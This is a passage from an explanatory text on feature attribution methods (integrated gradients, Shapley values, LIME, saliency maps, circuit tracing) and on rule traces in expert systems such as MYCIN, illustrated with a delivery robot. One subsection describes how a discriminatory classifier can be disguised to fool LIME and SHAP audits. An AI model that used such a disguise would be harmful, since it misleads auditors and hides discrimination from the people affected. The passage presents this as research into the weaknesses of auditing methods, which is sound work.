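However, the gradient at the actual input can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is entirely responsible for the output. The output of real networks also flattens out once the input contains enough evidence. If the robot's network already gives "pedestrian" a score close to the maximum, making the legs slightly brighter will hardly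 change it.

Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moving in a straight line to the actual input. At each point on the way, the method measures the gradient for every feature. The score of feature $i$ is its total change along the line multiplied by its average gradient:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

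Here $x$ is the input, $x'$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input's change of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points, and 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. The scores should add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. If they don't, the engineer adds more points. This takes far less computation than the Shapley value, which needs 10,000 runs of the network to go through a single order of arrival for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. But the method requires a model with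 usable gradients, which rules out decision trees.

Integrated gradients can also give different scores from the Shapley value. Take a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input with the value 1, because it's the smaller one at every point along the line. The Shapley value gives each input half, because neither raises the output while the other is still 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective, and it does seem to depend on what the person wants to know. Someone who wants to raise the output needs to increase the smaller input, whereas someone who wants to know which inputs were necessary has reason to name both.

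*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight-line path with a different one. The scores still add up to the same total, but two inputs with identical roles may no longer get equal scores.

### What replaces a missing input

All of these methods compare the actual input with something else, and the scores depend on what that is. In the worked example, the engineer used the empty crossing. If she instead wants to know what separates a pedestrian from a coat on a railing, her baseline keeps the person's shape but drops the distance and movement, so it scores 0.30. The remaining 0.60 is split between distance (0.25) and movement (0.35), and shape gets zero. The network and the scene are the same, but shape no longer has the largest score, and movement now scores higher than distance.

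Being able to choose the baseline can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi discuss an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets no credit, and the explanation concentrates on things the applicant can change. The same flexibility would let a lender keep an embarrassing input out of an explanation, so anyone who receives one should ask what the baseline was.

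Instead of using one baseline, the engineer can draw replacement values from data. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) sorts the options used with Shapley values by what they assume it means for a feature to be absent. The table applies four of them to the robot.

| What replaces a missing input | What the scores account for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
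| Its value in one chosen scene | The difference from that scene | The scores depend heavily on the choice |
| Its value in randomly chosen past scenes (marginal) | The difference from the average past scene | Unreal mixtures, such as a pedestrian's shape with a bus's speed |
| Its value in past scenes that match the inputs still in place (conditional) | How each new fact changes the score one would expect | Hard to estimate, and can credit inputs that the network ignores |
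| Its value in past scenes with a chosen output, such as a score below 0.80 | The difference from scenes where the crossing was clear | Somebody has to choose which outputs count |

The conditional option can give credit to inputs that the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a simple model of how diabetes progresses on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten inputs, but the conditional method also gave credit to the other seven because they carried information about those three. In an audit for discrimination, this could make a model appear to use a characteristic that it doesn't. The conditional option avoids unrealistic combinations of input values, and it may suit a researcher studying patterns in the data. For an engineer who wants to know what her network responds to, a fixed or marginal replacement is probably better.

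The name "SHAP" can refer to either option. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional option, but Marzouk and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees, typically calculate the marginal one. The two agree when the inputs are independent, which is rare in a street scene, where an object's shape is a good predictor of its speed.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They trace the methods to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the input is compared with, what path connects the two, which altered inputs count as close, and what quantity the method passes back through the network. They want researchers to publish these choices along with the scores. An operator who gives an investigator a list of scores should do the same, because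 the investigator can't interpret a score of 0.433 for shape without knowing that it is relative to the empty crossing.

### Saliency maps

For camera images, attribution scores usually appear as a saliency map, a heatmap in which the brightest areas are the pixels or patches with the highest scores. Some of the earliest maps used plain gradients, which have the flattening problem described above. Integrated gradients score each pixel, while LIME scores each patch. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a photograph of an acoustic guitar that the Inception network had misclassified as electric. The highlighted patches contained the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake was understandable.

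A black baseline image can produce misleading scores. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this baseline, in which an object-recognition network detects almost nothing. But the formula multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so black pixels score zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this with a killer whale, whose black parts score zero even though they make up much of the animal. The same would happen with a pedestrian's black coat, and the engineer could wrongly conclude from the map that the robot's network had ignored the coat.

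The article goes through several alternatives, and each has its own problem:

- An image in which every pixel is as different as possible from the original avoids zero differences, but it contains a lot of information about the original, so it hardly stands for absence.
- A blurred copy is an intuitive picture of missing information. It favours edges and fine detail, because smooth areas look much the same after blurring.
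- Random noise favours no colour in particular, but some of its pixels will match the original by chance. Averaging over many noise images reduces this effect and takes more computing time.

What the map shows also depends on how software draws it. In that article, the software adds up the scores for a pixel's colour channels, drops the minus signs and caps the highest values so that a few extreme pixels don't dominate. Dropping the minus signs makes a pixel that lowered the network's output look the same as one that raised it. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the signs when they examined a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the damaged spots had positive scores and the interiors had negative ones, which suggested that the network relies mainly on the boundary.

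Even a good map shows only where the important pixels are. If it highlights the pedestrian's legs, the engineer still doesn't know whether the network responded to their shape, their colour or their contrast with the road. Researchers have also tested in several ways whether such maps reflect the network at all.

### Attribution in language models

If a language model controls the robot, as in the agent design described earlier, it outputs a sentence such as "take the footbridge". An engineer can attribute that sentence to words in the prompt, examples from the training data or quantities inside the model. Researchers worked on all three in 2025 and 2026.

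For the prompt, the existing methods carry over with small changes. The features are tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. Sundararajan and colleagues had already applied integrated gradients to a translation network, where the German "morgen" got most of its credit from the English "morning". *TokenShapley* (2025) brings Shapley values to the tokens in a model's context. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more direct comparison, between the probability of the whole response with a token in the prompt and the probability without it:

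$$A=\log\frac{P(\text{response}\mid\text{full prompt})}{P(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt without the token})}$$

If deleting "crowded" from the robot's prompt makes "take the footbridge" a quarter as likely, the word's score is log 4, or about 1.39. This measure is easy to understand, but it considers one token at a time. If the prompt also mentions that the crossing is "busy", deleting either word may change very little, so both would get low scores even though the pair was decisive. The Shapley value gives such words some credit by averaging each word's effect over combinations of the others, but it takes much more computation.

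Attribution to training data is useful when the problem lies in what the model learned, for example when an engineer wants to know which documents led it to prefer footbridges. Retraining the model without each document in turn would take far too much computation. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) instead adjusts the model in opposite directions, by gradient descent and gradient ascent, and compares how well the two versions predict the training examples. Examples on which they differ strongly are likely to have influenced the output. The method's estimates agreed well with the results of retraining models from scratch.

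Searching the training data for similar text takes less computation. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that draws a heatmap of the user's prompt and finds the documents closest to it in the training data of OLMo, a language model whose training data is available to search. These documents may have had no effect on the model's output, and the search may miss documents on other subjects that did, so the results are more useful as leads than as explanations.

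The third approach scores parts of the model itself. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) scores internal components as well as input tokens, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) attributes outputs to a model's internal representations and weights. Researchers still use integrated gradients for comparison here, scoring components such as attention heads (which move information between tokens) instead of pixels.

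Attribution graphs also show how quantities inside a model affect one another. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in 2025, starts by building a replacement model. Parts of a language model are hard to interpret because each unit contributes to many unrelated things, so the researchers replace those parts with transcoders, which are trained to give similar results using units that are easier to interpret. These units are also called features, although they are inside the model and aren't inputs. One might be active whenever the text is about an obstacle.

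For a given prompt, the software then calculates how strongly each active feature and each input token directly affects every other feature and the scores for possible next words. The documentation of an open-source version, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, also lists error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoders did not reproduce. For the robot, a graph might lead from the words "person on crossing" through a feature for obstacles to the word "footbridge". A list of scores for the prompt would include the input words and the output word but not the feature that connects them.

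*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, so the method isn't limited to toy systems. The graph describes the replacement model, and it explains the original only as far as the two work alike. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. Engineers can check a link by setting a feature to a different value and running the model again. If they switch off the feature for obstacles and the robot still chooses the footbridge, the graph has probably missed something.

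## Feature attribution: how the scores are tested and where they fail

The engineer's Shapley values for the robot's 0.90 are calculated correctly, but they could still explain the network poorly. There is no record of why the network produced a given output, so researchers test attributions indirectly. They remove or add features in order of score, scramble the network to see whether the explanation changes, or build a model for which they already know how the features determine the output.

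### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test removes features one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and runs the model after each removal. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test adds the features to a blank input in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Removing shape from the real scene lowers the robot's output score from 0.90 to 0.20, while removing distance lowers it only to 0.60, so ranking shape above distance passes the deletion test.

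The two tests can rank the same explanations differently. Suppose one explanation attributes the 0.90 only to distance and another only to movement. Removing movement leaves 0.50 and removing distance leaves 0.60, so the movement explanation does better on deletion. But movement alone gives 0.10 and distance alone gives 0.20, so the distance explanation does better on insertion.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency correspond to the removing and keeping in this example. The third measure, infidelity, is the average squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. The authors argue that auditors must justify their choice of measure by the explanation's purpose.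 In the United States, for example, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant the principal reasons. They examined a bank's proposed procedure for picking those reasons with Shapley values and found that the legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices but did not settle others.

The results also depend on what the tester puts in place of a deleted pixel. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. The ranking changes even for a model that only adds up weighted inputs. For such a model, integrated gradients is among the best methods if the tester sets deleted inputs to zero, but plain gradients are among the best if the tester adds random noise to those inputs instead.

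Insertion gave steadier rankings, but probably for a bad reason. The test starts from an image made entirely of filler, and 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike those the network had learned from. An engineer may learn little about how a network reacts to a real street by testing it on one that is mostly grey. Picard and colleagues found that the usual fillers either leave information in the image or make it look unnatural. They reduce the problem by generating a filler from the network itself.

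*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts scores as faithful only if they predict the effect of changing the input and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. A developer can meet the training condition for a new language model by hiding some of the words during training, but this doesn't help an engineer who has to explain a network someone else has already trained.

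Some checks are too easy to pass. One compares the sum of the scores with the total change in the output, and Sarpong and Commey point out that methods whose scores are designed to add up to that change pass it trivially.

Deletion tests can also reward features that have no statistical link to what the model predicts, according to *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Such a feature, called a suppressor, helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature. The robot's network might use the street lighting to correct the image's brightness, although the lighting doesn't indicate whether anyone is on the crossing. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients also assign importance to suppressors. This is reasonable if the engineer wants to know what the network uses, but it would mislead anyone who reads the list as evidence of a pedestrian.

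### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the Inception network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and drew a new map at each stage. A network with random weights can't recognise birds, so if the map for a photograph of a bird stays the same, it doesn't explain how the trained network recognised the bird.

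Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that drops negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. The maps from integrated gradients still showed the outline of the bird after several rounds of scrambling the weights, but so many signs had changed that the correlation with the original map was close to zero. A viewer could easily miss this difference on a map that doesn't show signs.

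In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images. Integrated gradients still produced maps in which the handwritten digits were easy to see. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces similar pictures. If the robot's map traces the pedestrian's outline, it may look convincing only because it picks up edges in the image.

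Passing this test shows that a map depends on the weights, but the map could still be wrong. Failing isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make the network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier, so some of the change in a map may be noise. Even so, a map that looks the same whatever the network has learned is little use for debugging.

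### Planting a known cause

The images with two objects are an example of planting a cause. The researcher designs the task so that only one thing can determine the answer, then checks whether the explanation finds it. Unlike the other tests, this one has a right answer. But such tasks are much simpler than a street scene, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on the robot's network. A trained network may also have found a shortcut that the researcher didn't notice.

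Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, avoided the problem of shortcuts by writing the decision rule themselves. Their classifiers used only race or gender, and they then disguised them. The disguise exploits the fact that LIME and SHAP learn about a model from altered copies of a record, which look different from real records. It works as follows:

1. The cheat makes altered copies of real records and trains a detector to tell the two apart.
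2. If the detector classes a record as real, the biased rule decides.
3. If it classes the record as altered, a harmless rule decides.

The explanation tools mostly receive outputs from the harmless rule. The table shows how often the disguise moved the true feature out of first place when the harmless rule used a single feature.

| Data | What the biased rule used | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
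| 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 US communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 loan applicants in Germany | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was harder to fool because its scores have to add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread credit over several features. When the harmless rule used two features, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67% for the defendants and 71% for the communities. The classifiers disguised against SHAP also made the same decisions as the biased rule on only 75% to 91% of the real test records, while those disguised against LIME did so on all of them.

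These results show that a regulator can't clear a supplier's model by running LIME and SHAP on it, though they don't show that the tools mislead people about models that nobody has rigged. Comparing the model's decisions on real records by race would be a better check here, because the disguised classifiers still discriminate on those records. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack, but a defence of this kind may fail if whoever rigged the model has prepared for it.

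### Methods that disagree

Most people who use attribution never run any of these tests and compare methods instead. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees expected the scores to differ, but worried when the top features, their order or their signs differed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

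Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. On news articles, they compared each method's 11 highest-scoring words, and for most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same rank in both lists. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they scored the same patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of only 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

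Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. LIME and the Shapley values ranked the robot's inputs differently only because they weight the same eight runs differently. Disagreement is still a problem for people who have to choose between explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to another group of practitioners, 86% of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no way to decide.

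One method can also give different results for equally good models. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that classify electrocardiograms, trained on the same data from different random starting points. All of them performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The maps may all be faithful, since each network could have learned to use different parts of the heartbeat. But a cardiologist using the maps to learn which parts indicate disease would get a different answer from each network.

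*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that part of this problem is unavoidable when features carry nearly the same information, and a computer has checked the proof. Suppose a pedestrian's height and width almost always vary together. One network may rely on height and another, equally accurate, on width. A faithful ranking must put height first for one network and width first for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking must place one feature above the other, so no ranking can be all three. The paper's preferred solution is to combine the scores of many models. The result describes the group, but an accident investigator needs to know about the one network that was running in the robot.

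### What complete and linear scores can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive score does not necessarily mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and that a score of zero does not necessarily mean that the feature makes no difference, though people often read scores this way. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the total change from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

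The idea of the proof fits into four steps. Suppose a pedestrian is 5 metres away and the baseline distance is 20 metres.

1. Choose two opposite behaviours near 5 metres. In network A, the score rises if she comes slightly closer, and in network B it falls.
2. Let both networks use only distance. Because the scores have to add up, distance then gets the whole difference between the output at 5 metres and the output at 20 metres.
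3. Bend each network's curve somewhere between the two distances, so that both give 0.90 at 5 metres and 0.10 at 20 metres. This doesn't affect what happens near 5 metres.
4. Distance now gets 0.80 in both networks, so nobody can tell from the 0.80 whether the score would rise or fall.

The full theorem extends this to any attribution value and any pair of behaviours. It requires only that some baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood and that the type of model be flexible enough to bend this way, as neural networks generally are. If a rule for reading the scores correctly identifies rising models at least 70% of the time, it will correctly identify some falling models at most 30% of the time. Someone who ignored the scores and guessed "rising" 70% of the time would do just as well.

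This describes the worst case, which might not occur in real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They used each method's scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, then found the true answers by varying the feature and running the network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

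The scores are still meaningful despite the theorem. It doesn't apply to linear models, where most methods recover the model's behaviour correctly, and plain gradients reliably predict the effect of sufficiently small changes. The 0.80 also correctly measures how much of the difference from the baseline is due to distance. But the Court of Justice suggested telling customers how far different data would have changed their result, which a list of SHAP scores can't show.

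### The dispute over Shapley values

Joao Marques-Silva, a computer scientist, and his colleagues make the more basic objection that even exactly calculated Shapley values can credit features that had nothing to do with a decision. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with three yes-or-no features, which could describe a robot that uses its camera by day and its laser by night. If the camera detects nobody by day but the laser detects somebody, the robot reports nobody. It would report the same whatever the laser detected.

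The laser still gets a Shapley value of ⅛. Here, the value of a group of features is the average output when those features are fixed and the others vary freely. Fixing the laser's "yes" first raises the average from ½ to ¾, because it might be night. Fixing it after only the camera's "no" raises the average from ¼ to ½. The laser therefore adds ¼ in three of the six orders in which the features can be fixed and nothing in the other three, for an average of ⅛.

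Such cases are common among small functions. Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four features. In 99.67% of them, the scores gave credit to an irrelevant feature for at least one input, and in about 62%, they ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for at least one input. These percentages overstate how often the problem occurs, since a function counts if just one of its 16 inputs is affected. Across all functions and inputs, there were about 105,000 wrong rankings in just over a million cases. The problem also affected between 3% and 59% of the inputs in decision trees trained on six small public datasets. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that it can occur with any number of yes-or-no features, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples for models that output numbers.

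How serious this is depends on what counts as irrelevant. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the output. The Shapley value is guaranteed to be zero only for a feature that changes nothing in any combination, and the laser does matter at night. Its score of ⅛ correctly measures how much the laser reading changes the expected output. But people who receive a list of scores want to know about this decision, and they would probably be surprised to find the laser on the list.

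In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, the same critics, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), blame the value function, which assigns a number to each group of features, rather than Shapley's way of dividing the total. They propose value functions based on whether the output stays the same, which remove all the known bad cases. For example, a group could get a value of 1 if fixing its features guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. Daylight and the camera reading then score ½ each, and the laser scores zero. *The Explanation Game* (2025) puts such corrected scores into practice.

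A similar change would help the engineer with her coat on the railing. If she replaces each score in her table with 1 for a blocked crossing and 0 for a clear one, only the combination of all three inputs gets a 1, so shape, distance and movement each get ⅓. These equal shares match the fact that removing any one of the inputs would unblock the crossing. But she can no longer see from the table that removing shape lowers the score far more than removing distance does.

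Changing the value function doesn't make the calculation exact. Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the ordinary SHAP software with exact Shapley values on 3,200 inputs with six to ten features. The two rankings of the features matched for only 3.5% of the inputs. Létoffé and colleagues suggest changes to the software that remove some of the known faults with little loss of speed.

### Testing a specific question directly

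The newest results suggest that attribution is better at finding which features matter than at predicting what changing them will do. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features inside a language model, then changed the features and measured the effects. The SHAP scores had a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of the effects and almost none with their direction. The weights of a simple linear model had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. Because 0.26 is a modest correlation, the SHAP scores are a rough guide to which features to examine first.

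An engineer with a specific question about a model can often answer it by running the model on altered inputs instead of using attribution scores. For example, the engineer might want to know whether the output changes by more than 1% when the ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray change by up to 5%. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect at least 90% of the models for which this is true, with no false alarms. This figure assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so testing a whole camera image this way is impractical, and somebody has to choose which features to test.

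*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with more than 40 signatories, calls for experts to verify the outputs of opaque systems and stop relying on post hoc explanations to win users' trust. For a pedestrian deciding whether to trust the robot, a good record of tested crossings is probably more useful than a heatmap. But if the robot fails one of those crossings, the engineer still has to find out why, and the paper accepts that such explanations can be useful for debugging. She could use a heatmap to identify the coat on the railing as a possible cause, then remove the coat and run the network again.

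## Rule tracing: listing the rules that led to a decision

The rest of the detour is easier to explain than the 0.90. After the network produces that score, the robot's software applies two written rules and can log each one as it runs, creating a rule trace. The idea goes back to MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections and antibiotics.

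### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

MYCIN contained if-then rules that its developers had obtained from medical experts. It worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, by finding the rules that could establish the organism's identity and turning their conditions into new goals. It prompted the doctor for any facts it needed about the patient. Every question therefore belonged to a chain of goals, and the doctor could type WHY to go up the chain or HOW to go down it.

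*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN displayed rule 37 in English. It had already established the organism's shape, the result of a laboratory stain, and that the organism could live with or without oxygen. If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, these facts would be strong evidence, with a certainty of 0.8, for a particular family of bacteria. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN cited rule 3, which used the family to identify the organism. The doctor then used HOW to ask about the organism's ability to live with or without oxygen, and MYCIN cited rule 27. For the stain, MYCIN answered "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered.

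MYCIN took these answers from its history tree, a record it built during the consultation. For each goal, the tree listed the questions MYCIN had asked and the rules it had tried, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. MYCIN could therefore also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. The rule language had only 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the software could translate any new rule into English without anyone writing text for it.

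MYCIN's WHY command began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the system's developers, the first version displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The developers later surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for such a program.

### The delivery robot's trace

If the engineer starts from the footbridge and asks HOW at every step, the robot's log gives her four entries.

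| Entry | Where it came from | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Take the footbridge | Rule 2 | The crossing is blocked, and the wait of 45 seconds is over 30 |
| The crossing is blocked | Rule 1 | The score of 0.90 is over 0.80 |
| The score is 0.90 | Perception network | The camera image; no rule |
| The wait is 45 seconds | Prediction network | Recent movements; no rule |

The chain of rules ends at the two networks, just as MYCIN's ended at information the doctor had entered ("You said so"). But a doctor can describe how she did a stain test, while the engineer has only indirect methods, such as attribution, for explaining how the networks produced their outputs.

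She should also be careful with the word "blocked", which in the log means only that the score was above 0.80. If the network mistakes a cardboard cut-out for a person and scores it at 0.90, the trace will contain the same entries.

### Why bare traces disappointed people

MYCIN's developers expected that students could learn medicine from its rules, since experts had supplied them. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes building a teaching program, GUIDON, on these rules and being surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

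One of MYCIN's rules was that a patient under 8 should not receive the antibiotic tetracycline. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN could display only the rule and not this reason, because the rule worked without it and nobody had entered it. The rule is enough to remind a doctor who already knows about the teeth, but a student has to memorize it and has no way to judge when an exception would be reasonable.

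Other parts of the rules were misleading unless the reader knew why they were there. One rule required that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition had no medical role and only kept MYCIN from asking whether children were alcoholics. Clancey also found that the certainty numbers generally combined the strength of the evidence with a judgement about how harmful it would be to overlook the disease, so a reader would be wrong to take 0.8 as the strength of the evidence alone.

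The order of MYCIN's questions was only sometimes meaningful. Within a rule, the author's order could reflect a sensible plan, such as establishing that the patient has meningitis before asking whether it is bacterial. But MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order in which people had entered them, so often the only true explanation for asking one question first was that its rule had a lower number.

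Traces also contain steps that matter only to programmers. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. In one trace, three of the four steps recorded under a thyroid condition were mostly bookkeeping, such as adding the condition to a list. The fourth set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. A doctor would have to guess that this meant the program was about to lower the dose.

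Similarly, the delivery robot's trace shows that the wait was over 30 seconds but not why 30 seconds is the limit. Suppose the engineers chose that limit because the footbridge adds 30 seconds to the trip. If the city later replaces the footbridge's ramp with a longer one, the limit will be out of date, but the trace won't show that.

### Strategic and deep explanations

*Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a review of explanation in such systems, divides the attempts to fill these gaps into two groups. Strategic explanations describe the plan behind the steps, and deep explanations give the underlying causes that justify a rule. Both need knowledge that the rules don't contain.

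| Type | What the developers must store | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The rules and a log | The crossing was blocked and the wait was over 30 seconds |
| Strategic | The plan, separately from the rules | It checks the direct route first and considers a detour only if that route is blocked |
| Deep | The reasons for the rules | The footbridge adds 30 seconds, so a longer wait would delay the parcel |

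NEOMYCIN, a reworking of MYCIN for teaching, explained its diagnostic strategy. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes how its developers separated the diagnostic plan from the medical rules and wrote it as 30 tasks and 74 metarules. A metarule states when to start a task or apply a medical rule. None of the metarules mentions medicine, so the same plan might work for other kinds of diagnosis.

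When NEOMYCIN asked whether a patient had recently been in hospital, the WHY command displayed the reason, which was that the program was asking general questions about her medical history to complete its information. The HOW command listed what the program had done so far on a task, what it was doing and sometimes what it would do next. Because the plan was general, the program could state it either in the abstract or with the details of the case filled in. For example, it could explain that it asked about fever because fever is strongly associated with infection.

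Hasling and colleagues report that people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate explanations of strategy. NEOMYCIN also stored no reasons for its metarules, so a student could learn that it asks general questions before specific ones, but not why that is a good idea.

Swartout's XPLAIN gave deep explanations. His starting point was that programmers use the reasons for a rule while they write the program and then leave them out, just as a recipe can list baking powder without explaining what it does. He therefore had software write the program and keep a record of how it did so:

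1. People supply a domain model, which contains facts about causes. Low potassium makes the heart more likely to develop a dangerous rhythm, and so does digitalis.
2. They also supply general principles. One is that if a finding in the patient makes a drug's harmful effect more likely, the dose should be lower.
3. An automatic programmer starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals, matching the principles against the facts, until it reaches basic operations.
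4. The programmer keeps the whole tree of goals. When the doctor types "why?", another program finds the current step in the tree and puts the principle and facts behind it into English.

When XPLAIN prompted the user for the patient's potassium level, it could explain that low potassium and digitalis can lead to the same dangerous rhythm, so it would reduce the dose if the level was low. When it then prompted for calcium, it gave a shorter explanation that pointed out the similarity to potassium. It also marked bookkeeping steps so it could leave them out of explanations for doctors.

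XPLAIN's reasons have an advantage over reasons added afterwards, because XPLAIN used them to produce the code. But the method requires people to write down the relevant causes and principles before the program exists. Swartout also set aside several hard problems in automatic programming, such as recovering from dead ends, and his software had rewritten major portions, but not all, of the digitalis program.

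A deep explanation also has no natural end. Clancey notes that explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds, and that people are usually satisfied once an explanation reaches something they already know. A satisfying explanation can therefore be false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have discredited this account, but it still helps people remember the rule.

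Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared the three types by showing them to 20 practising auditors alongside a simulated system's conclusions. Explanations that justified the conclusions changed the auditors' attitudes more than traces or strategies did. This fits Clancey's and Swartout's complaints about traces, but the group was small and the study measured acceptance, which an explanation could also increase for bad advice.

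### Extracting rules from learned models

A neural network has no rules to log, so researchers produce them afterwards. VIPER does this for a policy, which is a function that chooses an action in every situation. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced it to turn a network that controls a machine or plays a game into a decision tree. VIPER needs the trained network, an environment to run it in, and the network's estimates of how much reward will follow from each action. It then repeats four steps:

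1. Run the current policy and collect the situations it gets into. The first round uses the network, and later rounds use the latest tree, because a tree's mistakes lead to situations that the network would have avoided.
2. Label each situation with the action the network would take, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training sample in which situations appear more often if a wrong action would be costly.
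4. Train a new decision tree on the sample.

At the end, VIPER returns the tree that performed best. The weight of a situation $s$ in step 3 is

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

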